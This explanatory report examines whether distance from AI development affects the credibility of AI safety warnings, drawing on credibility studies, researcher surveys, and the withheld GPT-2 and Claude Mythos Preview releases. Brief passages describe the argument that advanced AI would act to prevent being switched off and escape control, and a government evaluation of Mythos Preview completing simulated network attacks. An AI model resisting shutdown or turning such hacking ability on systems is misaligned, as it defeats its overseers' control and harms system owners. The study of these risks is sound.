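# AI safety warnings and the practice of AI development: how the distance between them affects credibility

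## What the gap is and why it might affect credibility

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Part of the field deals with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The most extreme form is existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Some safety specialists, whose main job is studying or reducing these risks, work at universities and non-profit organisations. Others work at frontier AI companies, the few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general models.

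Critics of AI safety warnings object that outsiders don't know how companies build AI or what customers do with it, and that insiders have something to sell. Anyone who accepts both objections in full will have trouble finding anyone whose warning counts, because people usually learn how AI systems work by working for someone who makes money from them.

Salvaggio (2025), an artist and researcher who looks for where generative AI breaks, makes the complaint about distance in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He compares conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a still hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work) to church services for someone else's faith. He finds "an unshakable belief in imagined threats" there and too little discussion of what existing systems do. He thinks the believers' evidence is poor, but he doesn't think they are lying.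 He describes them as well-meaning experts and professionals, and he thinks it too easy to dismiss their faith as a grift.

His essay also briefly raises the complaint about interest, arguing that talk of machines that scheme and deceive helps keep up the promise that the product is powerful. On this view, a company's warning can also serve as an advertisement. Some safety specialists distrust insiders for a different reason. They advise engineers never to join a frontier company because they think the pressure to keep building distorts what employees believe and say. By that reasoning, an insider's reassurance should also be given less weight.

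### Three kinds of distance

"Too far from practice" can mean at least three things, and people in the debate switch between them. The speaker may be far from training and testing, and not know how companies train models, what they measure before a release, or how those measurements go wrong. The speaker may be far from use, and not know what customers do with the product, where it fails them, or how much people check its output. Or the speaker may be far from law. A person can understand a model thoroughly and not know how a legislature turns a worry into text that a regulator can apply to a particular firm.

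The same person can be close to one part of AI practice and far from another. An engineer who trains models all day may never have watched an insurance clerk use one. A consultant who has installed chatbots at twenty firms has watched many people use models but may never have seen one trained, because the supplier gives her only the finished model. Both are builders, meaning people who develop, ship or operate AI systems for a living, and each could accuse the other of not knowing how AI really works.

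Salvaggio mostly objects to how AI is used. He worries about organisations that put too much trust in brittle systems, and he would like to hear discussion of the Chevrolet Corvair, an American car whose design was more advanced than its safety and which led to changes in how manufacturers built cars. A reader could accept all of this and still worry about what a more capable model might do in a laboratory next year.

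He thinks the existential-risk movement has persuaded lawmakers and journalists far more effectively than the sceptics have, partly because its scenarios fit what decades of science fiction have led people to expect. This is one participant's impression, not backed by a count. But if he is right, distance does not always reduce a speaker's credibility, since someone far from customers can still be well received in a legislature.

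It is unclear how much closer contact would settle the disagreement about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed arguments about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include leading proponents and critics of AI. They used several language models to break each argument into premises and sort these into present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions and judged that 82% contradicted each other, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs.

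Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, but they agree about the current state of the technology, as the two sides usually do.

This matters for both complaints because a job at an AI company most obviously teaches present facts. An outsider who spent a year at one would learn a lot about current models but might still disagree with LeCun about as much as before. Experience building models could change his view somewhat, because it is relevant to the causal question of whether testing would reveal a dangerous fault before it did damage. The evidence is also limited. It comes from the guests of a single podcast, and Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasoning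 that speakers expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that convinced them.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Credibility is an audience's readiness to believe a speaker. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his associates divided it into "expertness" and "trustworthiness" (quoted in Mualla, 1986, *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising*). The audience wants to know whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth and whether the speaker would tell it.

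Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, showed how much an argument's stated source can matter. They gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students read the submarine article attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and others read the same text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

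Hovland and Weiss then measured net opinion change, the percentage of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position minus the percentage in which it moved away. Across the four topics, it was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. On submarines, the figures were 36% and zero. Yet the students learned about the same amount from both, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers out of four. Distrust of the source reduced acceptance without affecting comprehension. A policymaker who hears a warning from an AI company's employee may likewise follow every step of the argument and believe little of it.

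Students' prior opinions affected their judgments about as much as whether they trusted the source. They judged the conclusion justified in 71.7% of cases when a trusted source told them what they already thought, and in 50.0% when it told them something else. For distrusted sources, the figures were 51.2% and 36.7%. So when people say a speaker isn't credible, it is probably partly because they disagree with the speaker.

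Four weeks later, trusted sources had lost 10.7 points of their effect and distrusted ones had gained 7.4, which left the two almost level. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers had stopped connecting the content with its source. They did not expect this to happen where people associate a speaker so closely with his position that they think of both at once. This fairly describes the best-known people who warn about AI, and the chief executives too.

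These numbers are only limited evidence. The main analysis covers 61 students who had no choice about what they read. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist changed students' opinions slightly more than *Fortune* magazine did. The students rated only trustworthiness, and Oppenheimer presumably knew more about reactors than *Pravda*'s writers did, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of honesty from that of knowledge.

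In AI, the main difficulty is that the same job can add to a person's expertise and give listeners a reason to doubt her. Suppose a safety specialist leaves a university for a frontier company. Her expertise grows because she now sees training runs, failed tests and results that nobody outside will read for months. She also draws a salary, perhaps owns shares, and has colleagues she would rather not embarrass. She may be as honest as before, but her listeners have a new reason to doubt both her reassurances and her warnings. A reassurance protects the product, while a warning may advertise its power or invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A warning that clearly hurts the speaker's own interests ought to win back some trust, but outsiders can seldom tell how much a warning hurts a company or the people in it.

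### The certainty trough

So far the question has been how an audience sees a speaker. Closeness to a technology may also change what the speaker believes.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined how people's certainty about missile accuracy varied with their distance from the production of that knowledge. The people who produced the accuracy figures were less than certain of them because they knew how the figures had been arrived at. People alienated from the missile programmes were also uncertain. The confident people were in between, committed to the technology and using the knowledge without having produced it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the line starts high, dips in the middle to form what is called the certainty trough, and rises again.

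In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe gives an insider's view: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She and her colleagues keep checking climate models against observations, but she still relies on them, so this kind of doubt is compatible with using a technology.

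If AI follows MacKenzie's pattern, the people who train and test models should voice more doubt about them than the executives, resellers and keen customers who have built plans around them. Hostile outsiders should also be doubtful. The answer would also depend heavily on which practitioner one asked. A builder who runs a service on another company's model works with AI every day, but in MacKenzie's scheme she is still a user of other people's knowledge, which puts her in the most confident group.

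The pattern may not carry over to AI for several reasons. Missile accuracy is a single question about where the warhead will land, but arguments about AI mix the question of whether the technology works with the question of whether it could cause a catastrophe. Salvaggio mistrusts AI because he finds it fragile, while someone who fears extinction mistrusts it because they expect it to work too well. Both belong at the alienated end of the graph, though their doubts contradict each other. The graph also has only one axis for distance, but distance from AI development needs at least three.

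MacKenzie's curve is also hard to apply to the people who make AI models. An employee of a frontier company may produce the knowledge about a model, use it in her daily work and hold shares whose value depends on it, which puts her both at the near end of the curve and in the trough. On the curve, makers count as the best judges of what they make, but people who spend years on a model can grow attached to it. MacKenzie offered the curve as a schematic picture suggested by several pieces of research. It is a good reason to ask where a confident speaker falls on it, but it doesn't reliably predict what any particular engineer thinks.

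### Exit, voice and loyalty

An employee who comes to share the worry has to decide whether to stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. According to *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a later essay on Hirschman's ideas, strong loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, is likely to inhibit exit and may encourage voice.

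If the teaching at a state school declines, the parents who mind most are the ones who would attend meetings and press the head teacher for changes. They are also the first to move their children to a private school, if they can pay for it. The school then loses a few pupils and most of its critics, and it may carry on much as before. In cases like this, Hirschman wrote, exit was ineffective and voice was "fatally weakened" by the loss of the most quality-conscious customers. Exit works better in a competitive market where many firms sell almost the same thing and a customer's departure sends a clear signal.

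Hirschman applied the point to members of a group as well as to customers. He saw the same pattern in an argument against token integration in the United States, which held that lifting a few promising individuals out of a group weakens the pressure the group might have exerted together.

The staff at an AI company who worry most about catastrophic risk have the strongest reason to resign, and their resignations leave fewer people to object to a hasty release. If the company can replace them easily, their departures may not hurt it much. But someone who leaves can speak publicly, and an audience that dismissed her as an employee may now believe her because she has given up the salary. Her expertise starts to go out of date, however, because the company goes on to train models she will never see.

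In a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had assumed people generally lost nothing by exit, except where loyalty was present, and that voice demanded much time, effort and perhaps money. He now thought he had underrated voice, which can sometimes benefit the person who uses it. The original comparison was always doubtful for employees, because a shopper who changes brands loses almost nothing, while a researcher who resigns loses her pay and her ability to see what the company is doing.

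### The main camps

People who argue about AI warnings fall into loose camps, though quite a few fit none of them or more than one.

- "Doomers", as their opponents often call them, believe that AI more capable than humans could kill everyone or take control from humanity for good. Many of them want governments to slow or stop the development of such systems.
- Safety-minded staff at frontier companies accept that catastrophic risk is real and expect somebody to build very powerful AI in any case. They would rather that careful developers did it, and they try to improve the testing and the safeguards from inside.
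- Techno-optimists, or "boomers", see AI as an extraordinary opportunity to improve human life. They expect people to handle its dangers as they arise, through gradual development and countermeasures.
- Advocates of "responsible development" regard the focus on extinction as a diversion from more immediate harms such as misinformation and the disruption of jobs. They want policymakers to deal with those harms first.
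- Sceptics such as Salvaggio doubt that present systems are on a path to AGI at all. The danger that concerns them is that people will hand decisions to unreliable systems because they believe the systems are cleverer than they are.

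## How far apart safety research and industry practice are

Most of the measurements concern whether AI safety researchers study the systems that customers use, and whether the developers of those systems apply the research. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have counted papers, interviewed small groups and sent questionnaires to thousands of people, most of whom didn't reply.

### What safety papers study

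The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a paper mainly about how little AI safety research deals with racism against Black people. Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used language models to sort the papers and identified 2,182 as safety papers. The number rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when safety papers narrowly outnumbered ethics papers.

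The models also coded what kind of method or evidence each abstract mentioned. A paper could count under several headings.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The typical safety paper reports a model's test results using an automated metric, a score that a program computes, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. It does not report what happened after, for example, a bank gave the model to its customers. Only about 17 papers in six years drew on a deployed system.

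Nearly three quarters of the papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to behave as intended, rather than with catastrophe. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about dangerous-capability tests, biological risk, deceptive models or ways of keeping models under control.

Some of this follows from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. Their definition covers work on protecting highly capable systems against misuse, catastrophic risk and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend). They put most research on discrimination and privacy in the ethics class, and research on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate class. Those subjects are the most likely to involve deployed systems, so few papers on deployed systems were left to count as safety. Silva and Oduro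 also left out journals, workshops, preprints, company reports, and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Frontier companies publish much of what they learn from testing in their own reports, so the count misses some of the safety research closest to practice.

Silva and Oduro coded methods only for safety and ethics papers, so their count doesn't show whether safety research is further from deployment than machine-learning research in general. The 4.8% for ethics is also low. Abstracts can omit tests on live products, but a great many papers would have to be misclassified for the 0.8% to become a large share.

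### The people who write the tests

Many of those automated scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

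The developers hoped benchmarks would let people compare models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anybody used the ones they had made. One had put his on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but he still couldn't tell whether any company had used it.

The industry participants didn't use published benchmarks to make decisions about their own products either. They relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could adapt as the product and its users changed. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He thought a test prompt was valid only until somebody shared it, because new models would soon learn the answer. He also suspected that companies often publicised safety benchmarks for public relations.

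Evidently, a person can build safety tests at an AI company and still be far removed from how anyone uses them. The interviews also suggest that companies are partly responsible for this distance. Their internal tests are the ones that affect decisions, and companies rarely show those tests to outsiders. An academic who publishes a test that no product team needs may have had no way to learn what those teams needed. Li and colleagues want companies to describe their testing methods publicly and standards bodies to tell benchmark developers who is using their work.

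The researchers recruited five people through their own contacts and social media, so the findings can't establish how common any of this is. The participants' benchmarks covered topics such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not weapons or loss of control. Tests for catastrophic risks may be more closely connected to company decisions, since frontier companies have written some of them into their own safety rules.

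### Responsible AI inside companies

There is far more research on "responsible AI", the usual industry name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people doing this work.

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not think of fairness or explainability as part of their job, and some discovered bias in their systems by chance. Later studies describe regular testing procedures and dedicated job titles. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. But developers' awareness of these issues has grown faster than their ability to address them. They still lack training and support from their organisations, and they struggle to adapt general tools and guidelines to their own products.

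*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) describes a gap between guidance and practice. The researchers read 56 documents in which 29 organisations, including the OECD and the UN, urged developers to involve the people an AI system might affect, partly to give those people some power over decisions. They also surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten. The practitioners did consult people outside their teams, but mostly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. A company could therefore report plenty of "stakeholder involvement" without fulfilling the purpose of the guidance. Most of the survey sample came from Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants, so the survey is probably weak evidence about frontier companies in particular.

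The review by Deng and colleagues also depends mainly on what practitioners say about themselves. Interviews supplied the evidence in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Participants came mostly from the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI. Some of the rise in awareness may mean that practitioners have learned what they are supposed to say, although the new jobs and procedures are harder to explain that way.

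The bigger limitation for catastrophic risk is the subject matter, because a company could get much better at fairness testing, explanation and documentation without learning whether its next model could help someone make a weapon.

### What AI experts know about safety research

AI developers can also be unfamiliar with safety research. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from the field. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and roughly one in ten replied.

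One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI system trying to cure a disease and another trying to win at chess would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. Many arguments that advanced AI could escape human control depend on this idea.

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that at least 37% had. The 21% are those who said they knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. This is still a low level of knowledge about a basic argument in the field.

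But people often don't know technical terms from outside their own speciality. Some 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of how machines learn from data. The safety researchers knew the machine-learning terms slightly less well than the others. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Of the whole sample, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

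Field found that people who knew less about safety research were also less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

These results fit the opposite explanation equally well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and some of them go on to work in the field. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. The safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The correlation between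 knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting that statement had a magnitude of only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. About ten worried specialists who know the vocabulary could produce much of a correlation that weak.

Field ran an experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. Three of the four passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance.

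That result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation, but it hardly refutes it. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and reading for a few minutes doesn't make someone familiar with a literature. Following students before and after a course on AI safety would be a better test, particularly if the university assigned them to it at random. For now, it seems at least as likely that people who are already worried seek out the literature as that reading it makes them worry.

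### How far the concern has spread

In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, asked AI researchers who don't specialize in safety how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. It published the results in September 2026. If only safety specialists thought a catastrophe was possible, these other researchers would presumably put the probability close to zero.

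According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, the group sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey, and the mean was about 18%. Of the 1,489 people who answered across three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%.

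In the same survey, 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more priority, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who shares the concern about AI risk, uses the survey to argue that AI companies did not invent that concern to promote their products. He describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

He has a point, although nine out of ten people did not reply and those who did may have been unusually worried. Even if everyone who did not reply thought the risk was negligible, about 760 published researchers would still have put it at 10% or more. The survey is less informative about the people who build AI, because frontier companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample, so their researchers are probably underrepresented.

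It is also hard to know how literally to take the 10%. Respondents were estimating the chance of something unprecedented, and "permanent disempowerment" could describe quite different futures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions for the 2023 edition and declined to take part, objecting that many of them assumed the perspective of people who fear extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's leader replied to critics generally that people underrated the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings.

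But answers in the new edition depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Rewording a question about roughly the same achievement moved the answer by 56 years, so the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of catastrophe shouldn't carry much weight.

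Researchers express different concerns when the question is open-ended. A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of some 3,700 answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 11%, misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9% and jobs in 7%. Another 4% named the alignment and control of AI. The share worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. Karanam concludes that researchers tend to see today's AI as normal technology, a view that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology".

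The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster in some future decade and still worry most about the fake videos circulating now. AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the probability of extinction, while the London team recorded the concerns people raised unprompted. Together the surveys suggest that many researchers outside the safety field take catastrophic risk seriously, but few are preoccupied with it. Safety specialists can therefore easily overestimate how much their colleagues share their priorities, and developers can easily underestimate how many of their colleagues think the specialists might be right.

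Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, people can favour this for reasons other than a fear of extinction.

### Whether talk of extinction drives practitioners away

Some researchers think the safety field has widened the gap by how it presents itself. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying safety to existential risk may exclude people who want to make AI safe for other reasons. An engineer who thinks extinction scenarios are far-fetched may decide that safety is irrelevant to her work, and resist sensible precautions because she associates them with those scenarios. The public may also come to think that AI safety is only about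 extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want people to treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that made aircraft and medicines less dangerous, while research on existential risk continues.

They reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, selected from about 2,800 after a search that closed in November 2023. The largest group dealt with models that fail on noisy or unusual data, and only some of the papers addressed existential risk directly. This is good evidence that much ordinary engineering falls under a broad definition of AI safety. Under the review's definition, someone who makes an image classifier cope with bad data works on safety, but Silva and Oduro would classify the same work as reliability. How far safety research is from practice depends partly on whether such people count as safety researchers.

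Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite writers who dislike the association with extinction, but they did not ask practitioners whether it had put them off, so their review doesn't show that the existential framing drove anyone away. Other evidence gives modest grounds for doubting that it did. The number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count rose from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, when warnings about extinction were already prominent. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Neither finding settles the question, because people repelled by the framing would be less likely to write safety papers or answer a survey about safety. The worry is plausible, and interviewing engineers who considered safety work and rejected it would be a reasonable way to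 check.

None of these studies measures whether distance from practice makes a warning less accurate or less persuasive. To test accuracy, someone would need to collect warnings specific enough to turn out right or wrong, record what each speaker knew at first hand, and compare the results. Testing persuasiveness would require an experiment like Hovland and Weiss's, in which some readers believed a warning came from an engineer at a frontier company and others believed the same text came from an outsider. Field's experiment comes closest to this, but each group read a different text by a different author, so it can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument.

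## Two models held back from release: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

A warning about a particular model is easier to check than a warning about AI in general. OpenAI gave such a warning in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version from the public because people might misuse it. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics accused both companies of raising false alarms, and some now cite GPT-2 as a reason to doubt later warnings.

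### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Given an opening line, the model could continue for a page or more, though it was poor by today's standards. OpenAI reported in its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, that GPT-2 wrote reasonable passages about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but sometimes described fires burning under water.

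OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped that holding the model back would limit how many organisations had one at first and give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

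Many researchers disliked the decision. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described academic language researchers' response as largely negative. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Packt Hub collected some researchers' tweets about the decision. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open", spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the work was good, but that withholding the model made it look more impressive than it was and let OpenAI talk about saving the world.

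These critics knew the field well, so they could hardly be accused of distance from practice, although most could judge the full model only from samples that OpenAI had chosen. Others with similar experience disagreed. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), had spent part of late 2016 searching a dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence, and was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

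In May 2019, OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions and watching what people did with them. The February version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. It also gave selected research partners early access to the larger versions.

The delay probably achieved little. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release was not very useful because others could easily copy the work, but that it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which quotes her, the industry mostly chose instead to test models and add safeguards before releasing them.

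Outside researchers confirmed some of OpenAI's claims about the quality of GPT-2's text. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had helped select the generated samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that someone could adapt the model to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies.

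But when OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no one using it that way. It added that it could not know about every threat and that misuse would become more likely as text generators improved.

So OpenAI was broadly right about what the model could do, but it found little evidence of the misuse it had feared. That finding is fairly weak evidence either way, because it covers nine months in which OpenAI had released only the smaller versions, and the company did the monitoring itself. Spam written by a language model also looks much like spam written by a person. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too inaccurate for the detector to be used alone.

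### How people remember GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", but The Decoder quotes the phrase and attributes it to the company. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* says OpenAI deemed GPT-2 too dangerous for the public. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, calls the announcement the "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post".

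This paraphrase isn't absurd, because OpenAI did hold the model back over the danger of misuse. But it leaves out the company's doubts and the specific dangers it had in mind. OpenAI predicted that people might use the model to produce more fake news, spam and abuse, but someone who knows only the slogan could easily think it predicted a catastrophe that never happened.

GPT-2 is poor evidence against warnings of extinction, because OpenAI did not claim in its announcement that the model could cause anything like extinction. It is better evidence for Riedl's point that a company can attract a lot of attention by withholding a model while giving up very little.

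### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made much more specific claims about Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of 7 April 2026, said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers use to break into systems. The model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

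Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, and it promised up to $100 million in free usage. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but it hoped to offer other models of that class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

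Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview also doesn't contain the words "too dangerous to release", although Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* and Scientific American both say Anthropic made that judgement. Some readers greatly exaggerated the claim. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, quotes the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who took the news to mean that superintelligent AI was on its way, although Anthropic had written about software flaws.

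At first, outsiders could not check most of the findings. According to Scientific American, 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing them publicly would have helped attackers. Anthropic described some that developers had fixed. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so people could later confirm that it had known about the flaws in April.

The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body to which Anthropic had given early access. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The institute estimated that the attack would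 take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance in hacking ability, but they don't establish that the consequences for economies and national security could be "severe", as Anthropic had warned.

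OpenAI soon had a model that could complete the same attack. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, GPT-5.5 finishes it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finishes it in 6. Anthropic had predicted that such capabilities would spread before long, so the result counts in its favour. It also fits the view that Mythos Preview was one more step in a trend. Either way, withholding one company's model could give defenders only limited time.

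In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. It kept Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for a small group of approved users. The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

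### Marketing or caution

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He also suggested that the hype helped keep advanced AI in the hands of a select few. Altman knows how companies build such models, but he runs one of Anthropic's main rivals, and critics had made the same accusation against OpenAI over GPT-2.

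Marcus saw a "scare, hype, release" routine in the two episodes. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic, and that Anthropic's valuation rose after the alarm over Mythos. When Fable 5 came out, he wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and that Mythos was suddenly no longer too dangerous.

That description overstates the reversal. Anthropic had announced in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had safeguards, and it kept restricting the version without them. The shared authorship is also weak evidence, since people who sincerely feared misuse would also hold back a model on two occasions.

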